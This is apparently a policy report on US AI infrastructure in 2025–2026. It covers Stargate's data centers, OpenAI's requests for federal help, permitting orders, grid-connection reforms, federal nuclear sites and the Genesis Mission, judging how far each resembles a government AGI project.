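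The joint venture never really recovered. Gardizy (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*, reported in February that it had no staff. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, OpenAI had tried to build data centers by itself, failed to get financing, and gone back to Oracle and SoftBank for separate two-party deals. By April, OpenAI was calling Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

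Construction went ahead under Stargate. In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites. Together with Abilene and some capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave, these came to nearly 7 GW and over $400 billion of planned investment. The partners expected to "secure" the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of the year. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported this as a promise to "reach" the target, which a reader could easily take to mean 10 GW of working data centers.

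OpenAI counted contracted capacity toward its 10 GW goal. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on April 29, announced that the company had passed 10 GW, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) specifies that the 10 GW had been signed for. OpenAI reached the goal well ahead of the original date of 2029, but if the total was only slightly above 10 GW, it had about 7 GW at the end of January and missed its end-of-2025 target. The count had also become looser. Two of the new gigawatts came from Amazon, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule* points out, and Amazon was not among Stargate's founders.

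Signed plans also changed. The September announcement included a possible 600-megawatt expansion next to the Abilene campus. OpenAI later decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Crusoe leased the adjacent site to Microsoft instead. Epoch AI puts the site at 900 MW, which may be the same project with cooling included. No federal official is known to have influenced which company got the site, although it was part of a program that the president had launched.

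### How much of it is running

The first version of Epoch AI's survey, dated April 17, 2026, put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW. Four of the eight buildings looked finished in satellite images from March. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. That matched two buildings, which have about 103 MW of IT power each and would draw about 0.3 GW in total with cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI halved its estimate the next day. The two newer buildings had been complete on the outside before their computers were working, and Epoch AI later noted that fewer cars were parked beside them.

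Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW of IT power. Based on how long the earlier buildings took, Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, which would bring the campus to 824 MW and about 1.02 million H100e. The newest satellite image it lists is from July, when buildings 5 to 8 were still being fitted out, so 618 MW is the firmer number. Using the 824 MW estimate, Epoch AI ranks Abilene second among the world's known AI data centers by compute and third by power. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there.

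Abilene is a very large data center but a small part of what the partners announced. Its estimated cost of $31.2 billion, including chips, is about 6 percent of the $500 billion total. At the end of 2025, almost a year after the partners promised to spend $100 billion immediately, only two of its buildings were operating. Those two cost about $7.8 billion, though the partners were also spending on others.

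Most of the remaining capacity should arrive in 2027 and 2028 if there are no delays. At Shackelford County, the next large site, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects the first working building in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) expects that campus to reach full size in the last quarter of 2028. The two SoftBank sites, Lordstown and Milam County, look less certain. In September 2025 the partners expected Lordstown to operate in 2026 and thought the two sites could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. By April 2026, Lordstown had no large-scale data center construction and a local ban on future data centers, and Epoch AI expected Milam County to take until late 2028.

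OpenAI has kept adding projects anyway. In July, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reported on a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, a campus that size would cost far more than $30 billion with chips, so the figure probably covers the buildings and power equipment.

### The October letter and the "backstop"

With so much depending on borrowed money, OpenAI asked the federal government for help. On October 27, 2025, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), sent Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, a long list of requests. Most concerned electricity. China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51 GW. Lehane wanted a national target of adding 100 GW a year. He also proposed a strategic reserve of copper, aluminum and other raw materials.

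Two of the requests involved public money for the AI buildout. Lehane asked the government to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to AI servers and AI data centers. The credit was due to rise to 35 percent in 2026. If it had covered everything at Abilene, it would have been worth roughly $11 billion. He also asked for grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers and processed metals, and suggested the Defense Production Act as one source of funds. That would have used the act to subsidize suppliers, whereas in *AI 2027* the president uses it to take computers away from companies.

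Nine days later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government might help finance AI chips, and used the word "backstop" for a guarantee that would make borrowing easier. Critics took this as asking in advance for a bailout. Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had muddied her point. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, but acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories.

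Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, in which Lehane did not ask for guarantees for data centers. But he did ask for a tax credit for them, which taxpayers would pay for whether or not OpenAI got into financial trouble.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded for the administration on November 6, posting, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier developers, and if one failed, others would take its place. He did want to make permits and power generation easier. His reliance on competition is hard to reconcile with the start of The Project, when Aschenbrenner expected the government to conclude that AGI was too important to leave to competing companies.

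### Federal land in Ohio and a guarantee from Nvidia

The federal role grew in 2026 at a site that OpenAI's announcement does not call Stargate. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants for former Ohio uranium site* reports that the Energy Department owns a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, one of 16 federal sites it had listed for possible data centers. In March the department agreed to lease land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, which plans 10 GW of data centers and as much new power generation. In August OpenAI took a 20-year lease on about 8 GW of IT power, nearly ten times Abilene's (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and the first 800 MW should be available in 2028.

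The government also steered Japanese money to the project. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026) lists $33.3 billion from Japan for 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation. This is part of the $550 billion that Japan promised to invest under a trade agreement that lets the US president choose the projects. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy and Power America's AI Future* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the investment "a direct result" of the president's trade policies. The Japanese investment is the closest thing to federal funding in OpenAI's buildout. In the other direction, SB Energy has agreed to pay for new transmission lines and a faster cleanup of the government's site.

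Nvidia provided the backstop for the Pike County campus. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and supporting the company's credit for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy finds no other tenant, Nvidia will reportedly cover the shortfall on a sale of the site (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus in Ohio* puts the cap on these guarantees at $105 billion, with an option to support another 3.8 GW. Nvidia has an obvious interest, because the campus will use only its equipment. A private supplier thus took on much the same risk that critics had feared taxpayers would bear.

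### A national project or one company's suppliers?

| Question | The seven Stargate sites | Pike County |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Partial, at the low end: state tax relief, no known federal money | Partial: federal land and $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for power |
| Who owns the computers? | None | None |
| Who decides their use? | None | None |
| Is research pooled? | None | None |
| What can the state compel? | None | None |

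The case for calling Stargate a national project depends mostly on its size, its White House launch and the national security language around it. The Pike County campus strengthens the case because the government provided land and used a trade deal to finance electricity. The Energy Department has also said the campus "could" support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. The grade for deciding use would rise to "partial" if the department reserved capacity for that research, but it has not announced that it will.

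Everything else about Stargate looks much more like a set of supply contracts for one company. The partners argued for months over who would control the data centers, and no official settled the dispute. OpenAI's competitors have no access to the computers or the research. OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion without needing permission. The British government signed a deal with OpenAI for a Stargate project in Britain, but OpenAI put the project on hold in April 2026. The company blamed energy costs and regulation, while a British minister blamed the company's finances.

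It is less clear whether Stargate counts as mobilization. Federal action probably added little in Abilene, since construction there began before Trump took office and OpenAI would have needed computers under any president, but it probably added a good deal in Ohio. Stargate is closer to the privately funded buildout in *AI 2027* than to the cluster in Aschenbrenner's scenario, which Congress was supposed to fund.

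State and local governments have had more direct power over these sites than Washington. On November 19, 2026, Texas approved a gas plant of almost 2.6 GW for Shackelford County. The previous permit covered less than half of what the campus needs (both reported in Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-center permits until there were new rules. Earlier that month, voters around the country approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days after the vote, OpenAI renewed its promise to pay for its own electricity and grid upgrades and pledged to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local officials (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

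## The AI Action Plan and faster permits for data centers

The federal government controls only some of the permits and connections that a data center needs, and in July 2025 the Trump administration set out to speed those up. On July 23, six months after the Stargate announcement, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and President Trump signed an executive order on data-center permits. The plan covers far more topics than the order, but only the order binds federal agencies.

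### Ninety recommendations without a budget

The plan contains more than 90 recommendations, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases broad set of AI policy recommendations* (2025). McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) describes its goals as nonbinding. The plan's full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. The entry lists the plan as "enacted", but Congress never voted on it, and it creates no duty for any company. Agencies usually try to carry out a president's published plan, so it probably still matters. However, the plan provides no funding, so an agency that wants to act on it must use funds it already has or ask Congress for more.

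The plan has three pillars. The innovation pillar is mostly about removing regulations and getting people to use AI. The White House wanted agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to withhold some AI funding from states with restrictive AI laws. It identified slow adoption by large organizations, rather than a shortage of models, as the main bottleneck. The infrastructure pillar covers permits, the electric grid, chip factories and the training of electricians. The international pillar covers exports of American AI to allies, controls on chip sales to adversaries, and tests of AI models for national security risks. The recommendations never mention AGI, and none would merge AI developers.

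The White House wanted to widen access to compute. Startups and academics often can't afford the long contracts that large cloud companies require, so the plan calls for a financial market in compute, with spot and forward trading like that for commodities. It also calls for technology companies to share more computing with researchers through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot program. Both ideas would reduce centralization if they worked.

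In the AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies guaranteeing it "priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency. This recommendation comes closest to the AGI scenarios, in which the state eventually directs where compute goes. If the companies signed, the grade for compulsion would rise from "none" to "partial", because the government could then make them serve its orders first. The plan also mentions the Defense Production Act, but only as one of several ways to fund manufacturing technology.

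The security proposals are also milder than those in the scenarios. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons development "in partnership with" their developers, but the plan gives it no power to require the tests. Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials would help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees. The plan proposes new standards for highly secure data centers, but only for military and intelligence work. Aschenbrenner expected private developers to have to move their researchers to a secure site, but nothing in the plan would require this.

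### What the permitting order changes

The *Federal Register* published the order, number 14318, as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. Such a project qualifies for help in any of four ways:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of load.
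- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Any data center that meets the definition automatically passes the load test, so the other three routes matter mainly for suppliers. The order also covers power lines, gas pipelines, turbines, transformers, chips and the factories that make them. It names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power but not wind or solar.

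Most of the order is about environmental reviews. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), agencies must study the effects of major federal actions before taking them. The order gave agencies ten days to list their existing "categorical exclusions", which let routine work skip a full study, and told them to develop new ones for data centers. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits under the clean air, clean water and toxic waste laws, on private as well as federal land. A single endangered species consultation would cover ten years of common construction work at the chosen federal sites, instead of a separate one for every project. The Army had 180 days to consider whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for building in wetlands and waterways. Officials could also put qualifying projects on a public dashboard with a schedule for each review,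 which makes delays easier to see.

The president also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support these projects financially. The order suggests loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Any such support depends on money from Congress. Trump signed the order more than three months before David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Guaranteeing a new project is different from rescuing a failing company, so the two positions are compatible, but the administration was less opposed to sharing private risk than Sacks made it sound.

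Another clause makes federal money easier to accept. If aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the government lacks substantial control over the project, and the aid alone does not trigger a NEPA review. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate, this presumption would apply to as much as $15 billion of aid for the Abilene campus.

The order revoked President Biden's order on AI infrastructure, which he had signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It also directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land, and the Pentagon to lease out land on military bases when it saw a need.

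NEPA applies to what federal agencies do, so a privately funded data center on private land that needs no federal permit may never face a NEPA review. Many builders would therefore save no time from shorter reviews.

### One campus in Ohio

SB Energy's campus for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio, is a good test of the order because it should benefit more than most projects. It has an offer of federal land at the former Portsmouth uranium plant, and its 800-megawatt first phase is eight times the order's 100-megawatt threshold.

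However, the campus may start on private land. In *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, Forster (2026) reported in August that SB Energy's permit filings describe several data centers on a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the plant. The company had options to buy that land and planned to begin construction in October. The federal site is still undergoing a long cleanup of radioactive and other contamination, which may be why the company sought land nearby. If the first data centers are built on private land, the order's provisions for federal sites will do little for them.

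SB Energy applied to Ohio's environmental agency for permission to fill streams and wetlands. A nationwide federal permit could shorten federal permitting for such work, but a president can't waive a state permit. The company also needs a tax deal with local governments. A term sheet dated November 18, 2026, and published in Pike County's name (Pike County, 2026) would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay schools and other local bodies $1.5 billion if it built all 17 data centers, with $120 million of that due whether or not any building was running. County officials were still seeking public comment, and some sales tax terms depended on talks with the state.

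Electricity will probably take longest. The existing grid should supply most of the power for the first phase. Later phases depend on the planned gas plants and over $4 billion of transmission lines, and the buildout runs through 2032. The order lets companies seek faster permits and federal finance for factories that make turbines and transformers, which could increase supply in a few years, but it doesn't move SB Energy up any manufacturer's waiting list.

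A data center can open only when the slowest of these steps is finished. If an environmental review takes two years, a grid connection takes five, and both start on the same day, abolishing the review would save no time. *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, puts the usual wait to connect a user of 200 megawatts or more at five years or longer. If that is typical, faster permits help most where a project brings its own power or already has a connection.

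### Old nuclear sites for new data centers

The federal government began offering land before the order. The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later sought private developers for four of them (Paducah, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and the Idaho National Laboratory), according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Portsmouth moved ahead separately.

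| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | Agreement in March; lease still unfinished in late August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Department chose developers in July; lease still unfinished in late August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease negotiations announced in July |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department turned down all proposals for the time being |

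Private investors will pay for the Paducah project, which the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts at more than $100 billion. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and run the data centers, and NextEra Energy will own 2 GW of gas-fired generation and a large set of batteries. The partners expect to finish in 2031. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement. The department projects that cleanup of the old plant will finish in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

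Oak Ridge enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, and in 2025 an Energy Department official promoted the site's role in "Manhattan Project 2.0". The department was offering private companies two parcels totaling 245 acres, some of it inside a national historical park that commemorates the original project. Companies sent in proposals by December 1, but in August 2026 Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was turning them all down for now to concentrate on completing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases. A spokesman gave no other reason and didn't rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

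The three surviving projects total 12.8 GW of planned capacity, more than fifteen times the IT power of the full Abilene campus. The first phase in Ohio has the earliest opening date, 2028. That phase may be on private land, so the federal sites may have no operating data center until after the period when Aschenbrenner expected The Project to begin.

### The wait for a grid connection

The administration has less control over the grid than over federal land. States regulate retail electricity sales, local distribution and the location of power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power.

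On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked power to ask FERC to consider a national rule on connecting electricity users larger than 20 megawatts to the grid. State regulators objected, and their national association warned in April 2026 that federal rules would make it harder for states to keep power affordable for other customers.

On June 18, 2026, FERC took a narrower approach. It ordered each of the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend its rules for large users or propose better ones within 60 days, and to report within 30 days on how the operator would secure enough generation. According to the American Public Power Association, the operators had to address topics including faster studies of connection requests, protection for other customers against rising costs, data centers that share a site with a power plant, and users that can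 cut their demand when the grid is under strain.

The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the orders as an answer to Wright's request. But Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that FERC had done less than the administration wanted. American Action Forum thought the narrower approach would be safer in court and also quicker, because a national rule could take two to five years.

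Results have been slow, especially at PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic and Ohio. In January 2026 the administration and a bipartisan group of governors agreed to push PJM to hold an emergency auction that would make technology companies pay for new power plants. PJM then proposed to cut power at times to some large users that hadn't brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

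PJM tried again on November 16, proposing to study requests from large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). By November 19, five grid operators had filed reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). The one-year study is not directly comparable to the five-year wait, which also includes building lines and substations after the study ends. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argued that PJM's plan would slow down both new power plants and new customers. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members have a stake in the rules.

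### Local opposition and the evidence on speed

Some communities are making data centers harder to build. Anderson and Roane counties, which surround the Oak Ridge sites, have adopted two-year moratoriums, though these don't apply inside the city of Oak Ridge. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental advocacy group, wants an 18-month national pause while governments write rules on pollution and cost. No such pause is in effect. Opponents in Ohio and elsewhere mostly worry about electricity bills, water and strain on the grid.

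The administration is using federal land partly to get around this resistance. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, lists overcoming "growing local opposition" among the administration's aims. This can only partly work, because a data center on federal land still needs power from a grid that state regulators help to run. States can also change the price of that power. From January 2027, large users in Virginia must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and 60 percent of the generation, whether they use it or not.

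It is hard to tell how much time the federal measures have saved. The permitting order sets no target for time savings, and almost every large AI data center qualifies under it, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar projects without its help. Advanced Energy United, an industry group, credited grid operators with "significant progress" on their procedures for connecting new power plants, but as of June 2026 it saw no evidence yet that requests were moving faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*). The November proposals on large users still need FERC's approval, so they can't have shortened anyone's wait yet.

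Data center construction has boomed, but this is weak evidence that the permitting order had an effect, since work at sites such as Abilene began before Trump signed it. Portsmouth and Paducah are the most likely cases of real mobilization, because the government owned the land and tried to attract builders.

### Does helping every builder centralize AI?

| Measure | Who pays? | Who owns the computers? | Who decides their use? | Is research pooled? | What can the state compel? |
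|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | None | None | None | None | None; partial if cloud companies sign emergency agreements |
| Permitting order | Partial if Commerce provides finance | None | None | None | None |
| Federal sites | Partial: federal land, plus Japanese money for power in Ohio | None | None | None | None |
| FERC's orders | None | None | None | None | None over AI companies; the orders bind grid operators |

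The order could make the AI industry more concentrated because it helps only those who build above a certain size, although it doesn't transfer chips, researchers or decisions from one company to another. On Epoch AI's figures, a 100-megawatt data center costs nearly $4 billion including chips, which puts the order's benefits out of reach for universities and most startups. The White House only recommended a compute market for them, whereas it helped large builders through a binding order.

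The order could also reduce concentration, because slow permits protect companies that already have sites and power, so faster ones may help newcomers more. The companies developing the three federal sites are SoftBank's energy company, an investment firm and an engineering contractor, none of which trains frontier models. They could rent space to a small AI company as easily as to a large one, although OpenAI has already taken most of the Ohio campus. The order probably has a small effect on concentration, and it isn't clear in which direction.

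Federal land is different because officials choose who gets it. The Energy Department accepted one developer's plan in Paducah, Kentucky, and rejected every plan in Tennessee. The power to speed up one project and reject another gives the government some leverage over companies that need power quickly. In *AI 2027*, help with permits is among the reasons OpenBrain accepts federal supervision. A real administration could likewise make a lease conditional on security rules or model testing. The Paducah announcement covers electricity supply and continued cleanup, but it has no terms on how a tenant trains, tests or secures its models.

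## The Genesis Mission and the US government's own computers

Stargate and the federal permitting measures left the computers in private hands. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, the government runs its own system. The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Aschenbrenner had expected people in Washington to start making that comparison around 2026 or 2027, but about a project to build AGI. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science, and the order never mentions AGI.

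### A platform for scientists

The White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Energy Department to build and operate an American Science and Security Platform. The platform should combine supercomputers at the national laboratories, secure cloud systems, federal and private datasets, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents and robotic laboratories. In a search for a new material, for example, a model could predict which compounds have the right properties, a robotic laboratory could make and test them, and the results could improve the model's next predictions.

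Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the Mission and chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, to lead it. Kratsios, at the White House science office, coordinates the other agencies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the Mission will draw on 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. It also sets an overall goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

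That goal will be hard to check. Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that Gil gave Congress several measures of success: the laboratories' AI computing capacity, the size and quality of their datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and whether scientists use them. These would show that the platform exists and has users, but not that American science has become twice as productive.

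### Seven deadlines

| Due | Task | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Energy Department submits at least 20 scientific challenges to the White House | Department published 26 on February 12 |
| 30 days after that submission | White House reviews the list and coordinates a longer one with other agencies | White House announced an expanded list on July 22 |
| February 22 | Department identifies available computing, storage and networks | Unclear; the order doesn't require publication |
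| March 24 | Department picks the first data and models, and plans how to add more datasets securely | Unclear, for the same reason |
| July 22 | Department reviews robotic laboratories | Unclear, for the same reason |
| August 21 | Department seeks to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Department showed a video of the platform on July 22 |
| November 24 | Department sends the president its first annual report | Unclear; the report goes to the president |

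The department may have met the January deadline even though it published the challenges in February, because the order required it only to send the list to Kratsios. The expanded list was probably months late, unless the White House had finished it earlier and held it for the July announcement.

The platform demonstration is the most important of these tasks, and it came a month early. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that it was a pre-recorded video, which played after several false starts and disappointed some of the audience. The video showed a "Model Access Gateway", where a scientist chooses an AI model, gets a digital key and starts work without going through procurement. A single sign-on lets people from laboratories, universities and companies use the same system. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's computing chief described this as both a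 technical and an administrative problem, which is plausible because the institutions have their own security rules. The order only told the department to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, so the video arguably satisfied it, but it was weak evidence that the platform worked for outside scientists.

### What the companies give and get

Twenty-four companies signed initial agreements with the department in December 2025. In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, a single point of contact for companies, universities and others that want to take part. The consortium had about 40 members in July and about 70 in November.

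The largest corporate contribution came in October, when eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Amazon Web Services, Crusoe, Micron and three other companies promised smaller amounts. Three frontier developers are contributing to the same government program, but they remain competitors. They are giving scientists access to their products, which doesn't require them to show one another how those products work.

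The pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). A credit probably costs a company less than its face value, especially if it has spare capacity, and scientists who get used to a product may later pay for it. Companies are contributing in the hope of future revenue, according to *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). Such contributions are much closer to an ordinary sales strategy than to the "voluntary" merger in Situational Awareness.

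Companies also take part in the research. The Department of Energy required large teams applying for its 2026 awards to have a private partner. The department's announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), lists 342 institutions in the first 278 projects, including 157 companies and 142 universities. But universities lead 168 of the projects, and companies lead 19.

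The order doesn't settle who will own the resulting models and discoveries. It requires the department to write policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions that come from AI-directed experiments, but sets no deadline. Private data keeps its existing legal protection when it enters the platform. The department wants to give up exclusive control of at least some models. Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in August that the department was asking researchers and companies for advice on building open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted from a government project, which was largely to keep model weights away from China.

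### How much of the money is new

The order provided no money, because only Congress can appropriate it. Many of the order's instructions apply only "subject to available appropriations".

Congress had already approved some funding in a tax and spending law of July 2025. The law gave the Energy Department $150 million to work toward "self-improving" AI models for science, mostly by preparing data. It gave another $115 million for AI to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In December the department announced $320 million of awards under the Genesis name. Zhang found that the awards seemed to mix new work with older plans, since the department had invited applications for some of them in 2024.

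In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for research teams. Small teams could get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department allocated $250 million in July. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports another $159 million for twelve large teams in October, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. Together, the two sums exceed the original $293 million, so the department probably found more money or counted some of it differently.

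The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), published on July 22, gives a much larger figure, made up of "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies. According to UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a newsletter from an association that connects universities with companies, these commitments include future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities as well as research awards. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* puts its contribution at about $110 million from fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2025 ended almost two months before Trump signed the order, so Interior would probably have spent at least part of that money anyway. If other agencies counted the same way, the $5 billion greatly overstates how much the Mission has added.

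For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis funding across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. That is about 1.5 percent of the estimated cost of OpenAI's campus in Abilene and a tiny fraction of the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, and temporary funding at 2026 levels was due to run out on December 11.

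Gil said in November that the Mission was "limited by funding". Some scientists worry that it is growing at the expense of other research. In an interview with Zhang (2026), published as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. If the reports were right, the diversion would still count as AI mobilization, but it would make the goal of doubling scientific output harder to reach. In December 2025, Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of the House Science Committee, supported the Mission but noted that the administration had proposed cutting the department's science office by 7 percent and had fired "world-class scientists".

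The Mission also has no law of its own. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that Gil wants Congress to pass one with bipartisan support. Without it, a future president could cancel the program, which Gil calls "a decade-long endeavor", as Trump canceled Biden's order on AI infrastructure.

### The laboratory supercomputers

The Energy Department has used supercomputers for decades, and it is now adding several designed for AI.

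| System | Location | Chips | Builder and likely owner | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD | AMD and Oracle; probably owned by Oracle | Running in November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Oracle; probably owned by Oracle | Due in 2026 |
| Solstice | With Argonne; exact site unclear | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Oracle; owner unclear | No date |
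| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Hewlett Packard Enterprise; probably owned by the government | Planned |

Solstice would be by far the largest computer in the department's laboratories. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes it as a 200-megawatt second phase after Equinox. If Solstice's chips perform like those in Nvidia's GB200 systems, it would match the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, or roughly a quarter of the full Abilene campus. Equinox would match about 25,000 H100s.

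The government may not own these machines. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood could not tell who was paying for Solstice, where it would go or exactly what research it was for. Lockwood thinks Equinox, like Lux, will be an Oracle "dedicated region", in which Oracle installs and runs its own cloud equipment in a customer's building. In that case the laboratory would be Oracle's customer, as OpenAI is at Abilene. This arrangement may get chips to scientists faster than a normal government purchase, but it leaves the government with less control than the phrase "DOE supercomputer" implies.

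The schedule is also uncertain. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gave the first half of 2026 as the estimate for Equinox. On November 20, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox was probably late, unless it was running without the Genesis label. The Mission also did not cause the two Argonne projects, Equinox and Solstice. The department announced them in October 2025, a month before the Genesis Mission order, and linked them to the order on data-center permits.

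Mission and Vision will serve the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The NNSA (2026) announced its plans for them there in July. Other agencies are buying computers too. The National Science Foundation paid for Horizon at the University of Texas at Austin, and it opened to its first users in November. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) calls it the most powerful academic supercomputer in the country.

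Scientists could still use far more computing than the laboratories have. In February, Gil told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that the gap was "massive", according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). Even with every planned machine running, the government would hold only a small share of the country's AI compute.

### OpenAI's case for "strategic compute"

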